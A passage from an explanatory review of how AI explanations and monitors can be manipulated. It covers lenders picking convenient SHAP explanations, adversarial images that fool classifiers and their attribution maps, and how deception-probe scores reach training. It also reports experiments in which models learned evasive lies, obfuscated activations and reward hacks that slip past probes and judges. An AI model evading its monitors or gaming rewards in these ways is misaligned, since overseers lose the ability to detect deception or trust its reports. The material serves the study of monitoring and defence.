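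Their explanations differ. If a model is a weighted sum of its features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose the average applicant arrived three years ago, and the lender refuses someone who arrived one year ago.

| Model | Score | Share of credit history | Share of years since arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 | −2 | 0 |
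| *x*₂ | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ | 1 | −6 | +4 |

With the first model, the lender can tell the applicant that the only problem was a short credit history. With *x*₂, it would have to admit that it refused the applicant for arriving recently, which could be grounds for a discrimination claim. With 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, it could report that the recent arrival counted in the applicant's favour. The same people get loans in all three cases, so the lender can pick the model with the most convenient explanation.

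None of these explanations misdescribes its model. The models do give different answers about someone who arrived three years ago and has one year of credit history, and SHAP uses such people in its calculation, but no such person ever applies. Rule of Thumb, which uses only real cases, would give the two features equal importance whichever model the lender chose. That stops the lender from choosing a model to get the explanation it wants, but the method also cannot identify which feature the model uses.

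The choice matters because the features listed in an explanation affect how much people trust the model. Baniecki and Biecek describe a user study in which several explanations of one model listed different features but were all accurate, because the features were correlated. People trusted the model less when its explanation included race or gender, and more when it included features that experts in the field would consider relevant.

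### Cooperative and adversarial settings

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that this ambiguity makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable wherever the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. Post-hoc explanations come from applying a method such as LIME or SHAP to a finished model that is too complex to read. The paper calls a setting cooperative when everyone wants the most useful explanation. Developers debugging their own model, for example, can learn something from each of four different explanations. A setting is adversarial when, for example, a bank has to explain a refusal to a customer who may challenge it. The bank can send whichever of the four explanations is hardest to contest.

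Bordt and colleagues identify several choices that give the provider this freedom:

- **The method.** They applied four methods to the same prediction by the same model, and the methods disagreed about which features mattered most.
- **The model.** On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) made the same prediction for 94% of patients. Their SHAP explanations could differ even for patients on whom they agreed.
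- **The counterfactual.** With a common type of model, each person in the German Credit data had more than 100 possible counterfactual explanations.
- **The reference set.** SHAP compares the applicant with other people, and someone has to choose them.

Changing the reference set can change the explanation even when the model, the applicant and the decision stay the same. Suppose a model adds an applicant's years of credit history to an income level from 1 to 5, and it refuses an applicant with one year of history and an income level of 3. Compared with customers who average three years and level 3, credit history's share of the difference in score is −2 and income's is 0. Compared with customers who average one year and level 5, credit history's share is 0 and income's is −2, so the explanation for the refusal switches from credit history to income.

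The paper concludes that a complex model has no single true reason for its decision. This is convincing for attributions, because a feature's share of the decision depends on a comparison, and nothing in the model determines which comparison is right. But some claims about the causes of a decision are not arbitrary. For any given model, the question "Would this applicant have been approved with two more years of credit history and everything else unchanged?" has a definite answer that anyone who can run the model can find. The ambiguity arises when a method condenses thousands of such answers into one short list.

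Requiring a provider to commit to a method before it sees the results could also limit its freedom. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines cherry-picking relative to an advance specification like this, which must be sound and independent of the outcome. Such a rule would stop a bank from choosing among 100 counterfactuals after the fact. But the lender with three equivalent models could accept any specification and still choose which model to use.

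Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize the argument in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* Many models can fit both what the recipient already knows, such as that the model is a decision tree, and its prediction for one person. An explanation is informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other people. They prove that SHAP explanations are not informative about decision trees of unlimited size, because a large enough tree can match the prediction and the explanation and still treat other people in any way. Giving the recipient several explanations doesn't solve the problem.

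They also prove that SHAP becomes informative when the recipient knows that the tree is small. The lender's models show why simplicity helps. An applicant who knows that the score is a weighted sum can work out the exact weights from the shares of −6 and +4. The applicant is two years below average on both features, so the weights are −6 ÷ −2 = 3 and 4 ÷ −2 = −2. If the model could be anything, the applicant could learn nothing from those shares about how it treats the next applicant. The results cover models that work on tables of features, so they do not establish that explanations of language models are uninformative.

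### Checking explanations or checking decisions

A regulator who tries to verify the explanations must be able to submit cases to the model and see its decisions, even just to check that an explanation has something to do with the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that a regulator with this access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how often the model approves people from different groups.

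The disguised COMPAS model supports their argument. LIME's explanations never ranked race as the most important feature, yet the model classified every African-American defendant, and nobody else, as high risk. Counting its decisions by race would have exposed the bias immediately, but the count would have to use real cases because artificial ones could trigger the disguise.

Counting decisions shows that groups have different outcomes but not which feature is responsible. The feature can matter because the law may treat a rule about credit history differently from a rule about arrival dates. No count could distinguish the lender's three models, since they make the same decisions. Individual customers are in a weaker position than regulators. Baniecki and Biecek report that a customer who can only query a remote service would need an impractically large number of queries to detect false explanations.

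The best reply to Bordt and colleagues is that auditors can have much better access. An auditor who can read the source code might well find a disguise like the one for LIME, because the model has to contain a second decision rule and some way of choosing between the two. Bordt and colleagues accept that a code review could in principle catch explicit manipulation, but they doubt it would catch subtler choices. If two types of model are both accurate, an auditor has little basis for objecting to a bank's choice between them, even if the bank chose one because of its explanations. A thorough audit also takes many people, and retraining a large team's system may be impossible in practice.

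Regulators could instead require inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree. The model then serves as its own explanation, so the company has no explanation method or reference set to choose. An auditor who saw the formula 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ would ask why a longer stay in the country lowers the score. Günther and colleagues' mathematical results also favor simple models. Bordt and colleagues expected such models to resist manipulation better but knew of no research that had tested them in an adversarial setting. However, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) report in *SoK*, a review of explanation methods in computer security, that small malicious changes to inputs can also affect interpretable models, although researchers have built more robust decision trees.

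Better access and simpler models remove much of the ambiguity about what a model computes, but the lender can still take the most basic option and use *x*₁. "Years of credit history" is a short, faithful and harmless-looking explanation of a rule that refuses exactly the same people as one that uses the arrival date. An auditor would discover this only by examining the data as well as the model.

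### Images that fool a classifier and its map

The best-known inputs that outside attackers use are adversarial images, which have been changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier choose the wrong label. For images, an attribution is usually a map that highlights the most influential pixels. The map for a normal photograph of a dog might highlight the dog, but the map for an ordinary adversarial image often looks strange. Researchers therefore proposed using the maps as an alarm as well as an explanation, by inspecting them to spot manipulated images.

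*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this alarm works when the attacker knows about it. The tests used two classifiers, 1,000 photographs that each classifier had labelled correctly, and four ways of making maps. One measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, one uses the classifier's activations, one replaces parts of the image with noise and observes the effect, and one is a separate network that learns to predict the map. The attacker had full access to the classifier and the map-making method, which an outsider would often lack.

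The attacks succeeded against the classifier and the map at once. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 96% to 100% of the images, compared with 100% for attacks that ignored the map. To compare the maps with those of the original photographs, the researchers divided the area both maps highlight by the area at least one highlights. If each map highlights 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 80 ÷ 120 = 0.67. The average score was above 0.5, the usual standard for a match in object detection, for all four methods, and above 0.9 for the separate network.

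The team repeated the test with a competition-winning classifier for skin lesions, and the average overlap was above 0.62 for every method. A doctor who checked whether the map highlighted the lesion would have seen nothing unusual, although the diagnosis was wrong. The map therefore failed both to explain what had changed the diagnosis and to raise an alarm.

### The gap between prediction and interpretation

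Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to what they call the prediction-interpretation gap. An explanation describes only part of what the classifier does, so an attacker can change the prediction without changing that part. To test this, they picked a wrong label for each image and, independently, an arbitrary explanation map, such as a highlighted circle in a random place. They produced both together, and the classifier gave the chosen label 99% to 100% of the time. They could also give an image a wrong label and the map from a photograph of something else. If the maps had fully described how the classifier reached its labels, it would have been harder to control the two independently.

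The sensitivity maps were the hardest to control, and a property of a related method, integrated gradients, suggests why. Integrated gradients gives each pixel a share of the difference between the outputs for two images, and the shares add up to that difference. If an attack raises the probability of a wrong label from 0.1 to 0.9, the shares must add up to 0.8, so their absolute values must total at least 0.8. A large change in the prediction therefore forces some change in the explanation. But 0.8 spread evenly over the 50,176 pixels (224 × 224) of an image in the study is about 0.000016 per pixel, too little to see on a map. The researchers acknowledge that the constraint may be too loose to prevent an attack.

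An image that deceived one type of map usually failed to deceive the others. On a scale where 0 means identical maps, images made to deceive the separate network were only 0.01 from normal on that network's maps, but 0.17 on the activation maps and 0.20 on the maps made with noise. Those last two distances are not far below the 0.22 and 0.28 for attacks that ignored maps. This fits the diagnosis, since each method captures a different aspect of the classifier's behaviour. It also suggests using several types of map together. The team proposed this but did not test it, and warned that attackers could adapt.

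The researchers tested a second countermeasure by training the map-making network on adversarial images so that its maps would change when the classifier's behaviour did. Manipulated images then produced visibly different maps again, while the maps of normal images hardly changed. This is encouraging, but it covers only one of the four methods. Defences also need to be tested against attackers who know about them. A detector that compared predictions before and after smoothing the image caught more than 97% of manipulated images, but less than 17% once the researchers adapted their attack to it.

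Explanations can also help an attacker deceive people. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, consider a doctor who misdiagnoses a scan that the model classifies correctly. An attacker could alter the scan so that the model agrees with the doctor. A plausible explanation would make the mistake more convincing, and could persuade an expert to accept a wrong label they would otherwise doubt. The paper gives a framework for such attacks but does not measure how often they would deceive doctors. Baniecki and Biecek describe an experiment on a simpler task, in which 140 people judged whether a model had classified film reviews correctly and manipulated explanations deceived many of them.

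Researchers have also used adversarial inputs to defeat monitors that read a language model's activations.

### What explanations give away

Even a faithful explanation can cause harm if an attacker sees it. Nadeem and colleagues point out that attackers use explanations in much the same way as legitimate users do, but with opposite aims. An explanation contains information about the model beyond its decision, and an attacker can use that information to copy the model, evade it or learn about its training data.

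The lender's model shows how an explanation can help someone copy a model. A competitor could never work out from scores alone whether the lender used *x*₁, *x*₂ or 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, because every real applicant gets the same score from all three. One SHAP explanation revealed the weights of 3 and −2 to anyone who knew the averages and that the score was a weighted sum. Explanations do not reveal larger models so completely, but they still help someone copy them. Nadeem and colleagues describe a study that used counterfactual explanations to make better copies of a model. A counterfactual helps because it identifies a case on the other side of the line between refusal and approval, often close to that line.

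Explanations can also reveal private information about people in the training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If all the training data came from patients at an HIV clinic, learning that the record was included would reveal that the person was a patient there. One study in the review found that the variation within an attribution map was enough to guess membership better than chance, and that the full map gave better results. Another study reconstructed training images more accurately with attribution maps than with the model's predicted probabilities alone. The review found little work on explanations that protect privacy.

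The main danger for an alarm is evasion. The review describes a study that used attributions to find the few bytes of a malicious program that mattered most to a malware detector, and changing those bytes was enough to avoid detection. Suppose a chatbot company blocks a request and tells the user which phrase had the highest probe score. A user with a harmless request can rephrase it or appeal, but an attacker learns which phrase to change. The company could instead show the explanation only to its own reviewers, who need it to sort real alarms from false ones, but then a user whose harmless request was blocked has to rely on those reviewers to notice the mistake.

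## How an alarm's readings reach training

A company can hide a probe's scores from its customers and still train its own model on them. Training can then lower the scores without any attacker, and sometimes without any developer intending to involve the probe. The scores can reach training in five ways, listed here from the strongest influence on the weights to the weakest. A developer can add the score to the loss and differentiate through the probe, subtract the score from the reward, let the score influence labels, drop the examples the probe flags, or use the score to choose between finished models.

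### A score in the loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. At each step, the algorithm computes a gradient, which gives how much a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If a developer adds the probe's score to the loss and lets the gradient pass through the probe, the gradient also indicates which change in activations would lower the score fastest.

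For a linear probe, that change is proportional to the probe's weights. The probe with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.2 gave activations of 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0 a score of 0.92. Subtracting half of each weight from the matching activation leaves 0, −1.25 and 1.4, and the score falls to 0.74. A second step of the same size lowers it to 0.43. The false report about the return label could still be identical. In real training, the algorithm can change the activations only through the model's weights, which also have to keep producing good text, so the score may fall more slowly.

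In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) warns that putting a probe in the training loss gives strong signals about how to break the probe. Developers are unlikely to do this without noticing, because someone has to write the code for it. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, also expects that adapting a leading company's highly optimised training software would be too much trouble without a large benefit.

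### A penalty in the reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer can subtract the probe's score from the reward without differentiating through the probe. The algorithm then receives one number for each answer the model samples, with no information about which activations produced the score. Suppose the cabinet agent writes two false reports that each earn 1.0 for the task, and the probe scores them 0.92 and 0.30. Their rewards are 0.08 and 0.70, so training makes the second report more likely.

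Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the exact difference between the two routes. If *s* is the score and π is the probability that the model writes a given text, the gradient of the average score is

average of (*s* × ∇ log π) + average of (∇*s*).

The left-hand term changes which texts the model writes, and the right-hand term changes the score of a text it has already written. Differentiating through the probe uses both terms, while a penalty in the reward uses only the left-hand term.

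Leaving a probe term out of the training objective does not protect the probe, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that ordinary penalties were enough to cause representation drift.

The form of the penalty also affects how much information about the score reaches training. A penalty proportional to the score rewards the model for every small reduction, such as from 0.92 to 0.91, while a penalty with a threshold conveys only whether the alarm went off. Wong and colleagues measure the monitor's overall influence by dividing the average penalty early in training by the average of the rest of the reward. If the task reward averages 2.0 and the penalty averages 0.3, the monitor's influence is 0.15.

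Developers would probably notice if they added a probe to the reward, but two companies have accidentally given the reward access to a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) discloses that in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the models that graded answers also saw the chain of thought. OpenAI had a policy against this and discovered the mistake only when it built an automated system to search for it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's reward function had access to about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought, and that the same error had already affected two earlier models.

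Even a rare influence can affect a large amount of training. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research notes that the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training samples. The true size of the run is a commercial secret, but if it covered ten trillion tokens and the reasoning changed the score in 1% of the samples this grader scored, the reasoning would have affected the reward for 1.5 billion tokens.

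Redwood Research suggests having someone read 100 random inputs to the reward function. If an error affects 8% of samples, the chance that none of the 100 contains it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. But an earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, and this check would miss an error that rare at least 99% of the time. An automatic test can cover far more samples. It alters the reasoning, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the reward changes. Developers could test for a probe's influence the same way, by altering its score.

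### A deception alarm for labellers

Developers often train models on the choices of labellers, who compare two answers and pick the better one. A labeller might prefer the cabinet agent's false report because the job looks finished. Suppose, though, that the labeller's screen shows a deception score of 0.92 and highlights "printable return label". The labeller checks the claim, finds that it is false and chooses the honest answer. The probe has helped a person understand an answer, and its reading has also affected the training data through the labeller's choice. The training algorithm receives only the choices, but thousands of them together contain information about which lies the probe detects and which it misses.

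The alarm's effect on training is easy to overlook because the alarm looks like a convenience for labellers, and the people who install it may have nothing to do with training. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, study how such an alarm affects the model. They imagine cheap labellers who prefer lies that they fail to notice, and expensive labellers who recognise lies and reject them. A lie detector decides which answers the expensive labellers review. Giving ordinary labellers a deception alarm amounts to the same arrangement, except that the same people fill both roles.

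The researchers built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples written by commercial language models. Each example has background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it happened and mentions that usage is up 12%. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

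The detector is a linear probe applied to the middle layer of a Llama model at the last token of the answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it and set its threshold on 3,250 examples, kept another 3,250 for the final evaluation and used the remaining 58,500 to train the models. Most experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on which the detector's AUROC was 0.993. Some used versions with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. By moving the threshold, the researchers could study detectors that caught between about a third and nearly all of the lies.

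They simulated the labellers with a formula. An undetected lie is worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, and the chance that a labeller chooses the lie over the truth is

e^(value of lie) ÷ (e^(value of lie) + e^(value of truth)).

This gives 73% for an undetected lie. For a detected lie the paper states about 5%, although the formula gives 12%.

Two methods then trained models on the labels:

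- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** works on the fixed pairs. It makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the model writes nothing during training.
- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** works on the model's own samples. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model, trained to predict the labellers' choices, scores them. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely.

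Suppose six of the eight answers are truthful and get a reward of 1, and two are undetected lies that get a reward of 2. The average is 1.25, so GRPO makes the lies more likely and the truthful answers less likely. The detector affects this step only through the reward model, which has learned from the labels what an undetected lie looks like.

### When lying pays

If the detector catches a share *t* of the lies, lying earns on average

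2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*.

Telling the truth earns 1, so lying pays when *t* is below one third. At a detection rate of 80%, lying earns −0.4.

The same formula shows why a developer might want the detector. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies. Cundy and Gleave calculate that a developer could train a detector and review everything it flags with 18,000 expensive labels. If the developer used those labels on randomly chosen answers instead, they would cover 15% of the answers, and lying would earn 2 − 0.45 = 1.55. Random checks would therefore encourage lying, while a detector that caught 80% of lies would discourage it with the same number of labels.

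However, *t* depends on which lies the model tells, and training changes that. Suppose the detector catches 90% of plainly worded lies but only 10% of evasive ones, and at first one lie in eight is evasive. The detector then catches 80% of lies overall. The average reward is −0.7 for a plain lie, 1 for the truth and 1.7 for an evasive lie. Training makes evasive lies more common and plain ones rarer, even though the average lie gets less reward than the truth.

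| Share of lies that are evasive | Detection rate *t* | Average reward for lying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 80% | −0.4 |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 3 in 4 | 30% | 1.1 |
| All | 10% | 1.7 |

The incentive reverses between the second and third rows, although nobody has touched the detector or its threshold.

The calculation leaves out whether the model ever writes an evasive lie, which matters because GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model samples. It also leaves out the KL penalty. An evasive lie earns 0.7 more than the truth, but with β at 0.1 the penalty cancels that advantage if lying raises the KL by 7. Finally, it leaves out errors in the reward model's predictions, which GRPO uses as rewards. Those predictions are worse when the reward model has few examples to learn from, and a detector that catches 95% of the 58,500 deceptive answers in the training data leaves only about 2,900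 undetected.

In DolusChat, the model can also always tell the truth and earn a reward of 1, whereas an honest attempt at a hard task can fail. In a coding environment built by Wong and colleagues, an honest attempt earned about 1.25 on average when the model solved 35% of the problems, and cheating against a 90% accurate monitor earned 0.8. By the same arithmetic, the two would earn the same reward at a success rate of 20%, so cheating becomes more attractive as tasks get harder.

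### What the models learned

With GRPO, the outcome depended heavily on the detection rate. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the trained models' answers were deceptive in some runs. A model trained with a 57% detection rate lied in 93% of its answers to 100 test prompts, while one trained with a 95% rate lied in 8%. At 57%, the average reward for lying under the formula is only 0.29, so a model limited to the lies in the dataset would have done better by telling the truth. The deceptive models had moved to lies that the detector missed, and almost all of their answers scored below its threshold.

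The models evaded the detector through their wording. Cundy and Gleave give the example of a question about whether anyone had verified a company's environmental claims. The dataset's lie scored above 0.999, while three answers from a GRPO-trained model, each at least partly false, scored 0.12 or less. Some of these answers were evasive or mixed true statements with false ones. The detector was still useful, because many of the evasive answers scored well above honest ones. A lower threshold would catch them but also raise more false alarms.

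A strong KL penalty also kept models honest, because it held them close to a reference model that rarely lied. At a detection rate of about 70%, deception fell towards zero as the researchers raised β, the weight of the penalty. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies, and at the lowest setting the answers all followed one stilted template. At a 90% detection rate, β made much less difference. The penalty would not help in the same way if the reference model were already deceptive.

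DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, whatever the value of β. One model trained with a detection rate of 82% lied in 15% of its answers. Copying the labellers' preferences would have produced lies in 17% to 23% of answers, depending on whether they chose detected lies 5% or 12% of the time. DPO therefore seems to have learned roughly how often labellers prefer a lie, but not how to write one that the detector would miss. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to DPO's lack of exploration, since both methods had the same data but only GRPO tried new answers. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that DPO left toxicity detectable by probes.

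These results offer limited reassurance about DPO. Before this training, the Llama model already lied in 22% of its answers, often in cases where the background facts included someone forcing the assistant to lie. A rate below 25% therefore mostly means that DPO did not make the model lie more. The study also used one dataset and small models that their developer had already trained to be honest. It found no clear trend with model size, although models of all three sizes were mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies.

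For the main detector results, too, the researchers fed each trained model's answers to the original Llama and ran the probe on the original's activations. Since the original model never changed, training could lower the score only by changing the text, so the study is good evidence about evasive wording. It does not show whether the probe would still work on the trained model's own activations, which an alarm in a deployed product would normally use. The paper plots scores from those activations for three models but does not analyse them, and it does not test whether a newly trained probe would catch the evasive lies.

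The labels did not directly reward the model for changing its activations. The reward model scores only the text, so two identical answers earn the same reward even if the activations that produced them differ. A penalty from a probe on the model being trained depends on those activations, so it can differ between identical answers.

### Dropped examples

A developer can also use the alarm to clean the training data. Suppose a set of 1,000 answers contains 200 lies, and the alarm catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. Dropping everything it flags removes 160 lies and 8 honest answers. The share of lies falls from 20% to 4.8%, but the alarm missed all 40 that remain.

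When answers are dropped from training, the weights receive no penalty for them and no information about how close the remaining answers came to the threshold. Wong and colleagues therefore consider dropping a weaker signal than a penalty, and in their experiments it prevented representation drift but not reward hacking. Dropping also requires the bad behaviour to be visible in individual examples. Fel and colleagues studied preference data that made a model more sycophantic, even though a language model judged less than 1% of the examples to be sycophantic. Filtering the data barely helped.

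Developers can easily filter data with an alarm without thinking of it as training on the alarm. If a monitor blocks flagged answers and the company later trains on completed customer conversations, the blocked answers are missing from the data. The effects can also carry over to later models. As Redwood Research notes, OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model could learn to write text that avoids an alarm even if its own developers never used that alarm.

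### Choosing between finished models

In the weakest route, developers use the scores only to choose which model to keep, not to change any training run. Matt MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives an example in which 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, so out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass. A developer who discards failures and tries new ideas until a model passes has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If the developer instead trained models to pass the test, and misaligned models could easily learn to do so, the chance would probably stay near 10%.

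An alarm's scores can influence the weights more when they are used during training than when they are used to choose among finished models. A 400-step run in the study by Wong and colleagues samples 102,400 answers, and an alarm with a threshold gives a yes or no for each one. Choosing the best of eight finished models takes only as much information as three yes-or-no answers.

But selection is expensive. Only 18% of the models in MacDermott's example pass, so the developer needs five to six runs on average. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, puts each run at $10 billion, which would bring the total to about $56 billion. The reply also argues that training on a test can be worthwhile if it produces enough extra aligned models to make up for weakening the test.

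Its other objection is that training ideas do not succeed or fail independently, because they come from the same community and rely on similar data. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of the ideas work or that none do. The average is still 10%, but if none work, the developer will keep trying until a misaligned model passes. This lowers the overall chance of ending up with an aligned model from 50% to 35%.

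In practice, developers also learn from failures. If a developer sees a bad deception score, changes the training data and trains again, the score has influenced the next model's weights. This is probably the easiest route to overlook, because every use of the score looks like an evaluation. MacDermott acknowledges that real developers search in this way and can overfit to the test, but expects this to be much less of a problem than training on the test directly.

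## What experiments on training against probes found

When a probe's deception score falls during training, the developer needs to know whether the model has stopped deceiving or the probe can no longer detect the deception. Several teams have tested this by training models against probes. Simple penalties often failed to stop the bad behaviour, and some of the original probes became much less accurate. A newly fitted probe could usually still detect what the old one missed, because a single probe uses only a small part of the information in the activations.

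### One direction among thousands

A linear probe measures only one direction, so in a layer with 4,000 activations per token, the activations can change in 3,999 independent ways without affecting the score. Training that lowers the score may therefore move the evidence of deception into directions the probe does not measure.

Two activations are enough to show the possibilities. Suppose a probe simply reads the first activation, and before training honest answers have activations of (0, 0) and deceptive ones have (2, 0). Training might change them in any of these ways:

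| Change | Honest answers | Deceptive answers | Old probe | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial turn | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | Works | Works |
| Move | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | Fails | Works |
| Nonlinear code | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | Fails | Fails |
| Erasure | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Fails | Fails |

With the nonlinear code, deceptive and honest answers both average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. A nonlinear probe could learn to separate them by multiplying the two activations, since the product is 1 for deceptive answers and −1 for honest ones. After erasure, no probe on this layer can tell the answers apart.

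Fel and colleagues found moves, nonlinear codes and erasure in a model that classifies photographs of birds, but mostly moves in language models. They trained Mistral-7B to stop giving harmful answers by adding a probe's score to the loss and differentiating through the probe. After 400 updates, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, while new linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher. A gentler training method rotated the direction from the average safe answer to the average harmful one by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84.

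*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes the same kind of shift in Llama 3 8B. The activations moved across a fixed probe's boundary early in training, and refitted probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees. Two directions at 90 degrees share no component, so a score on one does not determine the score on the other.

Frequent refitting might eventually push the information into a nonlinear code. Fel and colleagues tested this in a very small network by repeatedly finding and deleting the direction that carried an unwanted feature. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt the feature in a form that a new linear probe could detect. When they did it every 10 steps or more often, linear probes detected almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe decoded the feature almost perfectly and the network kept using it. This was a single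 run, and deleting a direction is harsher than penalising a probe's score, so the result shows that this can happen in a real language model but not that it usually does.

### New text or shifted activations

A model can also evade a probe by writing text that the probe would have misjudged even before training. Wong and colleagues call this semantic evasion, and they use the term representation evasion for cases where the model's activations shift instead. A developer can tell the two apart by running the same text through the trained model and a copy saved before training.

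Suppose the cabinet agent's old report scored 0.92 and its new one scores 0.30. The developer feeds the new report to the saved copy and gets 0.55. The saved copy has not changed, so the drop from 0.92 to 0.55 comes from the new text. The remaining drop, from 0.55 to 0.30, is a representation drift of −0.25. (Cundy and Gleave's main scores capture only the change in text.)

The two failures call for different remedies. If the activations have drifted, the text may be just as blatant as before, and a human reader or a newly fitted probe could catch it. If the text has changed, a new probe fitted to the old examples may also misjudge it. Wong and colleagues still consider drift the greater worry, because it could also break other interpretability tools without any sign in the model's answers.

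### The Obfuscation Atlas

Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied both failures in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Their models earned rewards for writing code that passed tests. A model could cheat by hardcoding the answers, so a program that should double any number might contain only the tested cases, such as 6 for an input of 3. The researchers penalised models when a deception detector responded to their activations.

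Training a model against a probe can have three outcomes. The model may remain honest. It may adopt an "obfuscated policy", in which it cheats but writes text that the probe misses, typically by justifying the hack. Or it may develop "obfuscated activations", in which its text is still deceptive but its internal representations no longer set off the probe.

Detector and KL penalties that were both strong enough could together produce honest models. A strong KL penalty also helped keep models honest in Cundy and Gleave's GRPO experiments.

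Activations drifted during reinforcement learning whether or not training included a detector penalty. A probe can therefore become less accurate during ordinary training that never uses its score, so a developer who keeps a probe out of training still has to check that it works on the finished model.

On this account, the detector penalty itself only encourages the model to write different text. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that theory predicts this for policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO, because a penalty in the reward does not directly lower the detector's score for any given text.

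### How plain penalties performed

Wong and colleagues wanted environments where a model would learn to cheat without any encouragement. They note that earlier studies, including the *Atlas*, had used special prompts, extra training or length penalties to get models to hack. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO in three environments:

- **Coding.** The model solves programming problems and earns 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. It can cheat by overwriting the tests.
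- **Medical chat.** The patient suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient.
- **Biographies.** The model earns points for detail, accuracy and quality, but detail counts double. Without a monitor, it learned to invent facts. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while its accuracy score fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

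They ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds and turned off the model's written reasoning. Most of the detailed results come from the coding environment, where they counted a run as reward hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers or if the answers collapsed into nonsense. All ten runs without a monitor counted as reward hacking.

Wong and colleagues tried to prevent hacking by subtracting 3.0 from the reward whenever a monitor flagged an answer. They tested this with a probe trained on other deception datasets and with a judge, a larger language model that rates each answer for signs of hacking. In most runs, the model still hacked. Models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer problems after training than before.

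In every run with the probe penalty, the model's text changed first. The model learned to hack in ways that the probe scored too low even on the original model's activations. The activations drifted only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour. A developer looking only at the finished model would find both failures and could easily conclude that drift had made the hacking possible. The drift was largest at the layer the probe read, smaller at a nearby layer and absent at an early one.

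The judge had no access to activations, so only the text could mislead it. In monitored runs, 29% of hacks came with an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. These explanations were slightly more common in the hacks that the judge missed. The text also misled other judges. In the three runs where the researchers checked, the judge used in training lost 43 points of accuracy, and three judges not used in training lost 30 to 34.

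### When hacking pays

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random. These monitors make mistakes, but the mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn. A monitor of this kind with 90% accuracy produces the average rewards given earlier. For a hack, the reward is

3.0 + 0.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8,

because the hack collects the full reward and the monitor penalises it nine times out of ten. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for code that compiles, 3.0 in the 35% of cases where the model solves the problem, and a false penalty one time in ten:

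0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25.

No change of wording can raise the reward from hacking above that. The table applies the same calculation to the real monitors, using the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured on answers from earlier runs, before any model had trained against the monitors.

| Monitor | Hacks caught | Good answers flagged | Reward for hacking | Reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
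| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

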